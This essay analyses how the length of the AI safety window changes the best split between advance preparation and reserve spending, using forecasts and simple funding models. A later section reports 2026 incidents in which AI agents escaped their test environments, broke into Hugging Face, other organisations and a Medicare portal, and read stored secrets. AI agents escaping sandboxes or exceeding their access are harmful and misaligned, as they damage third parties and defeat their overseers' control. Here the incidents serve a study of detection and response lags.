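# How the value of advance preparation for AI safety depends on the length of the safety window

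## What the safety window is and what can be done before it opens

The safety window is the period in which decisions about the safety of very advanced AI are urgent and can still change the outcome. Before it opens, researchers know too little about the systems that will matter, and most decisions can wait. After it closes, nobody can correct a mistake. Companies, governments and philanthropic funders who care about the result can prepare now, or they can hold back money, staff and computing power until the window opens, when they will know more. How they should divide their effort depends heavily on the length of the window, W.

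An AI system's capability is what it can do, such as write software, design an experiment or find a security flaw. Alignment is the work of getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. AI research automation means AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

Suppose that a company's AI systems take over most of its AI research. They write the code, run the experiments and increasingly choose which experiments to run, and each new model speeds up the development of the next. The company used to have a year or so between major models, which its safety staff spent testing the last one and debating the results. With AI doing the research, a stronger model arrives every few weeks. The company has to decide whether the current model should help train its successor and whether to keep it off the market. Such decisions once took years but now have to be made within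 months, and the effects of a wrong one may carry over into every later model. Ajeya Cotra led technical safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024 and now works at the AI evaluation organisation METR. She said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that progress people expected to take ten, twenty or thirty years might arrive in a year or two, or even in six months.

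Saving some work for this frantic period can make sense because it brings better tools as well as danger. *Slowing AI*, a short post on what changes near the end, lists stronger models that can speed up safety research, a clearer view of what the critical systems will look like, and governments that have started to pay attention. It also lists a more crowded field, and adds that many of these differences depend on whether people realise how near the end they are.

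### A concentration of decisions

People who work on AI risk often call this period "crunch time". One way to define the term more precisely is to weight every decision that affects how very advanced AI turns out, according to how much the decision matters and how much anyone could still influence it. Past decisions therefore get no weight. If the remaining weight is concentrated in one period, that period is crunch time.

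The most important decisions may not be concentrated in a single future period. They may already have been made, they may fall into several separate clusters, or people may lose influence so gradually that no period stands out. The timing also differs from person to person. An engineer at an AI company and a legislator can each affect decisions that the other cannot, so one may run out of useful things to do while the other still has some.

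Even a single crunch time poses different problems depending on its length. If it lasts one day, a handful of people use whatever they already have. If it lasts five years, organisations can hire, run experiments and change course, and there may be time to pass a law. These cases have so little in common that it may be better to plan for each separately than for an average of the two.

### When it opens and how long it lasts

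The time until the window opens is the timeline. It is a different quantity from W, though people slide easily from "soon" to "fast".

Most published forecasts concern the timeline. The forecasting group behind the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median dates run from 2027 to 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives its date in the title. These dates are uncertain. METR points out that the Automated Coder date in the AI Futures Project's own model can move from 2028 to 2049 depending on whether the length of the tasks that AI can complete is assumed to grow faster than exponentially. Forecasters also revise their forecasts quickly. In the AI Futures Project's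 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, about three months after the previous forecast.

A funder who believes that update has lost more than a year of preparation, but has learned little about whether the window will stay open for six months or six years. The timeline limits how much anyone can finish before the window opens. How much they need to finish by then depends on the window's length, W, because work that fits inside the window can wait for better information and tools.

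Cotra favours using early, powerful AI systems to do safety work. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she said that this plan needs a window of at least six months or a year without any drastic slowdown. The window needs to be that long whether it opens in 2027 or in 2040. If AI goes from broadly capable to wildly superhuman within days or weeks, the plan fails, and people would probably not notice in time.

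The timeline is perhaps a weak clue to the window's length. In the simulations behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), runs that reach the coding milestone early also tend to progress rapidly afterwards, partly because some assumptions make automation more powerful both before and after the milestone. A very aggressive feedback loop, in which each doubling of research speed takes less than about 70 percent as long as the one before, appears in 17 percent of all runs and in 35 percent of those that reach superhuman coding in 2027. Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, is not sure that the correlation is right. Part of him expects the opposite, since a late start would give the first automated researchers far more computing power. Given this doubt about the direction of the correlation, it seems unwise to infer that an early window will be short.

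### Published estimates of the length

The AI Futures Project gives 18 months as the time from the Automated Coder to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, assuming development at full speed. The group offers the number only "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the pace. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI regulation, adopts the same 18 months as its period of study, so it adds no independent support for the number.

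Eli Lifland, another forecaster in the group, has given probabilities, which are more useful to a planner than a single figure. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast, he gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive less than one year after the Automated Coder, and a 60 percent chance that it would arrive less than three years after. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as the best humans outperform the median professional. Lifland used his judgement to adjust a model's results, which were 26 and 43 percent. He raised the second number more, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and on the wider economy.

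The spread is this wide because two effects oppose each other once AI has fully automated AI research. New ideas keep getting harder to find, but the systems also get better at what the forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, each doubling of research speed comes sooner than the last, and the whole passage may take months. This happens in 38 percent of the simulations. With Lifland's median assumptions, taste improves too slowly, and each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that he did not expect much evidence either way within the next year. Anyone planning for the window should probably expect to do so without knowing W.

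Cotra's figure is shorter, and her period runs from the automation of AI research to uncontrollably powerful superintelligence. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025, she spoke of a default path of about 12 months. The show notes summarise her view as "perhaps a year or less".

Cotra and the AI Futures Project disagree less than their figures make it seem, because they are timing different periods. The AI Futures Project's 18 months start when coding is automated, which comes before the automation of research as a whole, where Cotra's period starts, because research also requires taste. The 18 months also end earlier, because a system that matches or beats top experts still falls short of superintelligence, where Cotra's period ends. Someone who accepted both figures would therefore have to expect the full progression from automated coding to superintelligence to take more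 than 18 months.

The safety window ends when people lose the power to correct mistakes, so neither stretch matches it exactly. Cotra's end point is closer to that moment than a test of expertise is. The moment is hard to define even in principle. The AI Futures Project considers several markers of irreversible takeover, including the day a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data centre, the day the US government can no longer shut down the leading AI companies, and the death of more than a billion people. It prefers the early markers because governments may have lost the power to intervene well before the late ones. A planner who uses a capability milestone as the closing date could therefore include months in which mistakes can no longer be corrected.

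Capability also rises unevenly over the 18 months. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and by the end of the period the models do research ten times as fast as at the start with the same computing power. If quadrupling the computing power also doubles the speed of research, as in his example, half of the total rise in capability comes in roughly the last three months. This pattern follows from assumptions, and nobody has measured it. Still, any model in which AI speeds up AI research will tend to show slow early growth that is easy to mistake for ordinary progress.

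In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, "is starting to happen across the industry". He argues, in Gan's summary, that slowing the gains in capability could give alignment research and testing another year or two. His claim that recursive self-improvement is starting is compatible with forecasts that the Automated Coder is still to come, because a process can start well before it is fully automated. Two well-informed people can therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether the safety window is open.

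All these lengths describe development that nobody deliberately slows, and proposals such as the AI Futures Project's pacing rules aim to change that.

### Four kinds of spending

Someone preparing for the safety window can put resources into finished artifacts, plans, commitments and a reserve. The first three count as advance preparation, which means things made, planned or agreed before the window opens.

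A finished artifact, such as a tested tool for monitoring AI systems or a hardened data centre, is ready to use when it is needed. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra gives the example of a stockpile of protective equipment and vaccines. The stockpile takes a long time to build, and she doubts that AI will help much with physical production by the time it is good at the dangerous things the stockpile is meant to guard against.

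A plan sets out who will do what if a particular thing happens. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI companies may need explicit plans for what to do if a training run produces a more capable model than expected, or if they catch a model trying to gain unmonitored access to the company's data centre. Plans take little effort to write, and a company can prepare them for many possible futures. But plans don't bind anyone, so the group wants internal rules that make companies follow them.

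A commitment binds an organisation, or at least makes it harder to back out. Cotra thinks the leading developers have made too few. She told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect AI to do much of the work of making later AI safe, but make no quantitative claims about how much of their AI labour will go to it. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able researchers might put only 100 of them on safety. She thinks this is the most likely way for the plan to fail, more likely than alignment proving too hard. A commitment made early has some chance of surviving the pressure to stay ahead of competitors, which will be strongest inside the window. Commitments can also be agreements between organisations, such as terms settled in advance with outside auditors.

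A reserve, of size R, is money, people or computing power kept uncommitted for use inside the window. It supports in-window work, meaning the research, negotiation and adaptation that people do after the window opens. Cotra and her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, discussed whether Open Philanthropy should keep billions of dollars in reserve to buy computing power when the window opens and set AI systems to work on safety problems. Because the price of computing power may jump at that point, she suggested holding some of the money in chips or in shares of companies such as Nvidia that would rise with it.

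An artifact loses value if it was built on a wrong guess about what people will need. A reserve avoids that guess, but turning it into something useful takes time, which a short window may not allow. People with a reserve also still need to prepare. Open Philanthropy usually approved grants by passing a junior employee's proposal up through two to four layers of management, and Cotra said that a billion-dollar bet on AI labour might need a different process, which she could not yet describe.

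## How the best split changes with the length of the window

A common view is that a short safety window favours preparation, because there will be little time to act once it opens, and that a long one favours keeping resources flexible. A very simple model gives this result and clearly shows which assumptions the result depends on.

Suppose a funder with a budget B must decide, before the window opens, how much to spend on preparation and how much to hold as the reserve, R. Preparation may rest on a wrong guess, so only a share q of its value, called the retained value, is left when people need it. Money in the reserve keeps its full value.

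The problem with the reserve is that it may not all be spent in time. Research teams and data centres can turn only a limited amount of money into useful work each month, called the absorption rate, k. They also can't start on the first day, because decision-makers take time to accept that the window has opened and organisations then take time to get going. If these lags add up to L, the usable window is U = W − L. At most kU of the reserve can be absorbed in that time, and any remainder is unspent when the window closes.

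The total value of a split is therefore

V = q(B − R) + min(R, kU)

where "min" means the smaller of the two quantities. While R is below kU, moving one unit of money from preparation to the reserve loses q and gains 1. As long as q is less than 1, that is a good trade. Once R reaches kU, moving another unit still loses q but gains nothing. The funder should keep adding to the reserve until it holds as much as people can absorb, or until the budget runs out:

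best R = min(B, kU)

A longer window raises U, and the best reserve rises with it, which is the common view.

### A worked case

The numbers in this example are invented and chosen for easy arithmetic. The budget is 100 units of money, preparation keeps 40 percent of its value, the lags last two months, and people can absorb five units a month. One unit of value is what one unit of money achieves when someone spends it usefully inside the window.

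| Window (months) | Usable window (months) | Most that people can absorb | Best reserve | Left for preparation | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 95 | 43 |
| 12 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| 36 | 34 | 170 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

In the three-month window, 95 units of preparation retain 38 units of value and the reserve adds five. A funder who held everything in reserve would get only five. In the 36-month window, a funder who held everything in reserve would get the full 100, while one who spent everything on preparation would get 40, as in any window.

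Between two and 22 months, each extra month of window moves five units from preparation to the reserve and adds three to the total. Beyond 22 months nothing changes, because people can already absorb the whole budget. A funder who is sure the window will last at least two years therefore doesn't need to know its exact length. But many of the lengths people discuss fall between two and 22 months. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra imagined society learning that it had six, 12 or 18 months until radical superintelligence. If the safety window had those lengths, the best reserves in the invented case would be 20, 50 and 80 units.

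The formula for the best reserve doesn't include q, so a funder facing a 12-month window should hold 50 units even if preparation kept 90 percent of its value. But q does affect how much value is lost when the split is wrong. When q is 0.4, each unit missing from the reserve reduces the total value by 0.6, and each unit that people can't absorb reduces it by 0.4. When q is 0.9, those losses become 0.1 and 0.9, so holding too much is by far the worse mistake. This difference starts to matter when the length of the window is unknown.

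The model's answers are so clear-cut partly because it assigns every unit of preparation the same value. A real funder would fund the best projects first, and a few of those might be worth more than anything people could do later, so the funder would probably prepare a little even for a 36-month window. This would make the results less clear-cut, but the best reserve would still be larger for longer windows.

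A more important limitation is that the model adds the value of preparation to the value of work done during the window, as if neither affected the other. Much of the preparation that people propose is meant to make that work go better.

### Preparation that raises the absorption rate

If a company signs contracts for computing power and sets up a process for approving large safety projects before the window opens, it can use more money each month during the window, so k is higher.

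When the budget is larger than kU, the best total value is qB + (1 − q)kU. One more unit of k therefore adds (1 − q)U, which is 0.6U in the invented case. That is 0.6 in a three-month window and 6 in a 12-month window. Contrary to the common view, the same preparation is ten times as valuable in the longer window, because a faster rate of work is worth more when there are more months to work in.

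The gain from raising k from five to six peaks at 10 units in a window of just under 19 months. It falls to zero by 22 months and is still zero at 36 months, because people can then absorb the whole budget at the old rate. Someone who expects a very short or very long window should therefore care much less about the absorption rate than someone who expects a year or a year and a half.

The model also gives the highest price worth paying to raise k by one. In the 12-month window, that price is 15 units, because the money for the contracts comes out of other preparation that keeps 40 percent of its value. In the three-month window, it is only 1.5 units. A contract that raised k by one and cost five units would therefore be worth buying only in the 12-month window. These maximum prices assume that the contract still works when the company needs it. An even chance of failure would halve them.

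Each month cut from the lags gives people one more month of work at the old rate, which adds three units of value in both the three-month and the 12-month windows. If the two options cost the same, a funder who expects a three-month window should cut a month of lag rather than add a unit to k, and one who expects a 12-month window should add the unit to k instead.

### Substitutes and multipliers

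Some preparation is a substitute for in-window work. If researchers solve a problem before the window opens, nobody has to solve it later. Other preparation is a multiplier that makes in-window work more productive. The distinction matters a lot if AI systems will do most of the research inside the window.

People who expect AI systems to do much of the safety research later sometimes conclude that human safety research today is marginal. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a short online essay, argues that this conclusion depends on an unstated "additive" assumption. In the additive model, alignment succeeds if the research done by humans and the research done by AI systems add up to a large enough total. The essay finds a similar assumption among people who campaign for a pause in AI development. Most of them admit that a pause can't last indefinitely, so unless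 they hope for a very long one, they seem to be counting on research going faster later.

In the multiplicative model, human experts become something like research managers. They choose what AI systems work on, supervise the work and judge the results, and the main limit on progress is how well they do this. Output is closer to human understanding multiplied by AI effort. The essay suggests that a unit of research experience gained today could be worth ten times as much in effective output at crunch time. It calls both models highly simplified, so the factor of ten is best taken loosely.

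The two models can give very different answers. Suppose that humans contribute 10 units of research and AI systems contribute 990. Doubling the human part raises the total by 1 percent if the contributions add, but doubles the total if they multiply. In the additive model, a longer window makes earlier human work a smaller share of the total, because AI systems have time to do more. In the multiplicative model, a longer window makes human understanding more valuable, because there is more AI work for it to improve.

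Suppose the funder in the invented case can spend five units to train supervisors who make all in-window work 10 percent more productive. With a three-month window, this training lowers the best total from 43 to 41.5, because the supervisors have too little work to improve. It raises the best total from 70 to 73 with a 12-month window, and from 100 to 104.5 with a 36-month window. In the simple model, the funder with a 36-month window did best by holding the entire budget in reserve, but that funder now does better by spending five units on training before the window opens.

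The gains from different improvements, before subtracting their cost, look like this in the invented case:

| Improvement made before the window opens | 3 months | 12 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation keeps 50 percent of its value, up from 40 | 9.5 | 5 | 0 |
| People can absorb six units a month, up from five | 0.6 | 6 | 0 |
| In-window work is 10 percent more productive | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |

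The common view is right for the first row, where preparation replaces in-window work and the question is how much of the preparation remains useful. For the other two rows, it mostly gets the direction wrong.

It is harder to say which row a real project belongs in, and readers of the essay disagreed. One commenter imagined a researcher who wants AI systems to solve a particular problem early in crunch time. The researcher could study the problem now to become a better supervisor, or could work on scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check themselves. Examples include monitoring a model's written reasoning, formally verifying its output, and having AI systems debate each other. The commenter expected oversight to help more, because supervisors' expertise wouldn't be the bottleneck for long, but people might be unable to use the most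 powerful models safely. Better oversight would let them use stronger models at the same risk of catastrophe, which would help everyone's research.

Another participant doubted that "the same risk" means anything. Experts' estimates of the chance of doom range from 99 percent to 0.0001 percent, and narrowing that range would take the kind of fundamental research that the commenter wanted to put second. The commenter answered that the relevant number is the chance that a particular, thoroughly tested model, used in a particular way, causes a particular catastrophe. If even that can't be quantified, a company can ask whether its safety team is equally worried about two plans for using AI.

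This answer seems good enough for choosing between two plans, since a team can rank them without agreeing on a probability. The objection still has some force, because the answer doesn't show that the team's worries match the actual danger. But the objection hardly supports the additive model. Both sides were arguing about which multiplier matters most, and neither said that early work counts only for the results it produces directly.

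People's use of current models gives some evidence that expertise matters. One reader of the essay said they got value from language models only when they almost knew the answer already, because several convincing wrong answers usually came before a correct one. This is one person's experience, and they weren't sure whether better models would weaken or strengthen the effect. Cotra describes a related problem with oversight in the 80,000 Hours interview. Checking everything that AI systems produce slows the work down, but not checking it may give the systems the power to take over. Oversight tools built in advance would ease this choice. They raise k in the simple model because they let people turn more computing power into work they can trust.

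The commenter who favoured oversight also named three kinds of work worth doing before crunch time. The first is whatever people need to speed up research safely. The second is work on problems that AI will do little to speed up, such as very conceptual questions and policy. The third is work on problems that a few years of human effort might turn into ones that AI can speed up, and the commenter's example is the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group.

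The simple model gives all reserve spending full value, so it fits conceptual questions and policy poorly. If AI labour can't do much about a problem, money reserved for it may achieve very little during the window, however long the window lasts. Suppose each unit of reserve spending produces only 0.3 units of value, while each unit spent on preparation retains 0.4. The funder should then spend the whole budget on preparation, even with a 36-month window. It therefore helps to estimate how useful in-window work on a problem would be before estimating how long the window will last.

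### A fuller model of spending over time

The simple model includes only one decision. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a funder who chooses how much to spend in each year before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most intellectual work. The paper uses optimal control theory, the branch of mathematics for finding the best path of decisions over time.

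Their funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and divides its spending between research and influence. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled people and safe models. Influence is the degree of control that the funder and its allies have over how others develop AGI, through personal connections or through policy. With Cook's guesses for the parameters, the yearly changes are:

- **Money:** interest, minus spending on research and influence.
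- **Research:** (research spending)^0.3, minus 3 percent of existing research.
- **Influence:** (influence spending)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 × a competition factor, minus 25 percent of existing influence.

The competition factor falls over time as more groups try to influence AI developers. Cook guesses that a given sum bought 60 percent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it could eventually buy 2 percent as much.

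The exponents have a similar effect to the absorption rate, k. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling research spending in a year produces only 1.23 times as much new research, so the same money produces more when the funder spreads it over several years. Unlike k, the exponents put no hard limit on how much money people can use. Cook and Corlouer also mention a possible extension in which scaling up slowly gives better returns than scaling up quickly, but they left it out to keep the model manageable.

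Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness. The probability that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so extra work raises the probability only a little at first, then a lot, then a little again. The computer searches for the spending path with the highest probability of success, averaged over the dates when AGI might arrive and discounted by 2 percent a year to allow for other catastrophes.

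Cook and Corlouer's main finding is that funders should spend between 5 and 35 percent of their capital a year; they estimated actual spending at no more than 3 percent. With a medium level of difficulty, the best average rate for the rest of the 2020s was about 30 percent a year if the median date for AGI was 2030, and about 12 percent if it was 2040. These numbers have little to do with the length of the window, because the model runs behind them contain no window. Only what the funder has built by the time AGI arrives counts. In an earlier model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, philanthropists likewise choose how much to spend before AGI emerges and how much to save.

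Cook and Corlouer's closest equivalent to a safety window is what they call a fire alarm, a signal from which the funder learns exactly how far away AGI is. After the alarm, the funder can spend part of its remaining money on last-minute work. In one run it spends 10 percent over six months, and the discounted probability of success is 36 percent higher than with no alarm. In another it spends 20 percent over a year, and the probability is 56 percent higher. These are relative gains, not percentage points.

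The difference between 36 and 56 percent reflects a doubling of the money spent as well as another six months. The funder spends 20 percent of its capital per year in both runs, so it spends twice as much in the longer one. To isolate the effect of length, the model would have to be run with 10 percent of the capital spread over a full year.

The appendix gives a hint of what that run would show. If the funder spends at a steady rate y for T years, its contribution to research in the equations is y^0.05 × T. The exponent is low because Cook expects extra money to buy very little research in an emergency. He lists panic, poor coordination, and the possibility that only a few people inside highly secure laboratories could do the most useful work. Doubling the money with the time fixed multiplies the contribution by about 1.04. Doubling the time with the money fixed multiplies it by about 1.93.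 So if the alarm runs used the appendix's values, almost all the extra research in the longer run came from the extra time. The gain in the probability of success is harder to divide between time and money, because it follows the S-shaped curve and because the path of earlier spending is optimized separately for each run.

The alarm also raised spending before it sounded, which is surprising because an alarm makes saved money more useful and so should encourage the funder to save. Cook and Corlouer speculate that the alarm works like a larger starting budget. A poor funder starts on the flat early part of the S-shaped curve and saves until it can afford to move past it. A richer one spends quickly because it can soon reach the steep part, where each bit of work does the most good. The prospect of effective last-minute work may likewise bring the steep part within reach.

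Another possible reason is that, in the equations, existing research makes spending on new research during the alarm period more productive, with an exponent of 0.3. Doubling the research done beforehand therefore makes this last-minute spending 1.23 times as productive. Cook reasons that a few highly skilled people will be working on the hardest problems and will need earlier work to build on. Early research thus multiplies the output of later spending, but by much less than in the multiplicative model, where doubling human understanding doubles the output.

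These results deserve caution, since Cook says he sometimes spent only five minutes thinking about a parameter. He also assumes that the funder believes the alarm at once and knows exactly how much time is left, which is unlikely in a real window. He did allow for some obstacles by guessing that only a tenth of the money could be spent, partly because some of it would be tied up and people might doubt the alarm.

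The alarm runs also have a technical problem. The economist Philip Trammell pointed out that the value of spending after the alarm, compared with spending before it, seems to depend on the units of money. Lowering the exponent makes the result smaller for numbers above 1 but larger for numbers below 1. At $400 million a year, measured in millions, an exponent of 0.3 gives 6.0 and the emergency exponent of 0.05 gives 1.3, so emergency spending does worse, as Cook intended. Measured in billions, the same sum gives 0.76 and 0.96, so emergency spending does better. Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, and that the model measures money in millions, so he didn't think the reversal affected them. He later called the way the model handles the alarm "subtly problematic" and said he hadn't computed the results with a corrected approach. The figures of 36 and 56 percent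 are therefore weak evidence about the size of the gain. The simple model also shows that a window can make earlier work more valuable whenever preparation raises the productivity of in-window work, so that idea doesn't depend on these figures.

Cook and Corlouer's appendix has a second model that divides spending differently. The funder has a stock of capacity that grows, such as skills, trust, people and general knowledge, and can use it up to produce direct work that soon goes out of date. With a median AGI date of 2030, the best plan uses 5 to 10 percent of this capacity a year. With a median of 2040 or 2050, it uses at most about 3 percent a year and lets the rest grow until AGI seems near. In this model, preparing and keeping a reserve are often the same activity. For example, training a researcher years ahead prepares for the window and also adds someone to the reserve who can work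 on whatever turns out to matter.

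## Estimating how much of the window is usable

The invented case subtracts two months from every window for lags, which is 67 percent of a three-month window, 17 percent of a 12-month one and 6 percent of a 36-month one. One more month of lag would use up the rest of the three-month window but would hardly matter in the 36-month one.

Those two months cover both the recognition lag, before decision-makers accept that the window has opened, and the mobilization lag, before useful work reaches full scale. Either is hard to guess as a whole. It is easier to split them into steps and ask how long each would take:

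1. An event occurs, such as a model showing an ability that nobody expected.
2. Someone detects it.
3. People inside the organisation agree on what it means.
4. They disclose it to others who may have to act.
5. Someone with the authority to decide chooses a response.
6. People and computing power move to the new work.

A company can recognise the window at the third step, but a government or outside funder usually has to wait for the fourth and then reach its own agreement. In 2026, several AI companies went through these steps after their models broke into other organisations' computer systems, and they published enough dates to measure some of the lags.

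### From the first sign to a response at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software themselves. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives dates for almost every step.

The agents first reached the internet on May 26 through a flaw in a shared software service. An internal team noticed almost immediately that agents were going online without permission and that one was using an improvised message board. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity test that were using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

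On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the service. The next day, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it, so the responders took it offline and repaired it. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8. The on-call staff had known about the message board since June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about it or understand why it mattered.

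OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's production systems from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*) and announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It connected its agents to the attack only on July 20. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the connection when its staff asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials they had found and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on July 21.

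OpenAI traced the attack nine days after it began, and 55 days after the day in May when agents first got online and staff began to notice. Nearly all of those 55 days went into the third step, working out what the signs meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts the May observations and the June alert among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

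The 55 days are a harsh measure, because the agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face in May, and the signs that mattered are easier to pick out in hindsight. There is also less independent evidence about this period. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and another research firm, Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of July 7 to July 13. Their analysis therefore leaves out how staff handled the earlier signs.

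OpenAI responded much faster to an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, the agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack on July 25. Four days later, it found and shut down one more version from the same model family.

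### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company began reviewing old transcripts on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. It notified those organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. The response took a week, but the earliest incident dated from April.

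The first scan also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, had already complained to the company in a letter about the April incident. Casar (2026) wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches.

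Another OpenAI agent got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian authorities on September 10, and that Services Australia, a government agency, took another five days to tell the national cybersecurity centre. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected to how long OpenAI had taken to notify the government. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported his own disclosure of the breach on September 23. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays within the government too.

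Google has acknowledged a similar case. Its Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a test in May, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, a Russian report from late September.

| Incident | Event | Company recognised it | Company or government made it public | Event to recognition | Recognition to publication |
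|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 21 | 9 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic, first three | April onwards | July 24 | July 30 | About 3 months for the earliest | 6 days |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | After August 31 | 6 to 8 months | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June | August | September 23 | 1 to 3 months | 3 to 8 weeks |
| Google, three companies | May | Unclear | By late September | Unclear | Unclear |

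In the cases with usable dates, the companies took longer to notice or understand an incident than to publish it. The Medicare case comes closest to an exception, but its dates are too imprecise to show which delay was longer. Efforts to shorten the lag should therefore start with detection and interpretation.

Disclosure still matters, because one company's disclosure can prompt another to start looking. Anthropic began looking two days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a broader review it had started partly because of Hugging Face. If OpenAI had kept quiet, both discoveries would probably have come later.

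The table contains only incidents that somebody eventually found. Any that remain undiscovered have longer lags than the known ones, so the true average lag is probably longer.

### How long mobilization takes

Stopping work is quicker than moving people to new work. OpenAI took five days after tracing the attack to halt the research model completely. It had already paused other risky uses of its most advanced models. It later paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that pause on August 18 but doesn't give its start date, so the time from the incident to the pause is uncertain.

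The time taken to restart training is perhaps more informative. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned training run while it built stronger safeguards, and restarted it on August 28. That was 39 days after OpenAI traced the attack. In those weeks, staff had to better isolate the research systems, extend the monitoring and test both. A company that wants to keep using its best models under tighter control during the window might face a similar delay.

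Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, becoming the second of the leading AI companies to reveal such a pause (Nolan, 2026). But Anthropic's best evidence on mobilization comes from before the July disclosures. In early April, its security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The company then moved roughly 150 product engineers and some researchers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

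This shows that a large AI company can redirect many people without waiting for a public crisis. The teams took two or three months to finish the job, so the engineers may have become useful much sooner. But fast mobilization shortens the lag only if people move to the right problem, and this effort missed the company's evaluations, especially those that outside firms ran, where the breaches were happening.

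Two months for both lags together looks somewhat optimistic against these dates. OpenAI took 55 days to get from the first signs to an understanding of them and another 39 to restart its largest run, a total of 94 days, which is slightly longer than a three-month window. Counting from the attack instead of the first signs in May gives 48 days, which is close to the invented two-month figure. A planner could reasonably try both 94 and 48 days.

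### Why a window may be harder to recognise than a break-in

Incident lags are only a proxy for the lag at the start of a safety window. A break-in is a definite event that leaves logs and has a victim who may complain, so investigators can eventually establish whether it happened. The opening of a window may consist only of faster research and somewhat better models, which give investigators nothing as definite to look for.

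OpenAI could decide on its own to switch off a model, but responding to a safety window may also require several companies, funders and governments to agree, and a government that needs a new law will take longer still. Outsiders also start late, since the public learned of the Hugging Face attack's origin 56 days after the agents first got online in May. A funder who depends on public announcements should therefore use a longer lag than the company does.

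In the worst case, decision-makers never recognize that the window has opened. They might think throughout that there is a 50 percent chance it has. If they insist on being confident before they act, none of the window is usable, however long it lasts.

A closer parallel is OpenAI's recognition that a new model, Astra, had become dangerous, since recognising a safety window would also be a judgement about capability. OpenAI had a written threshold for "Critical" cybersecurity capability, which a model meets if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company concluded on August 7 that Astra might meet the threshold and confirmed 25 days later, on September 1, that it did. Recognising a safety window would probably take longer, because OpenAI had the model, the tests and a definition written in advance, whereas there is no agreed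 definition of the safety window.

Organisations may also learn, which would make the 2026 figures too pessimistic. Anthropic's search in July began within two days of an outside warning, and both companies have since expanded their monitoring. But they have mostly learned to spot agents that break out of their test environments, and the next important warning sign could be different.

### What shortens each step

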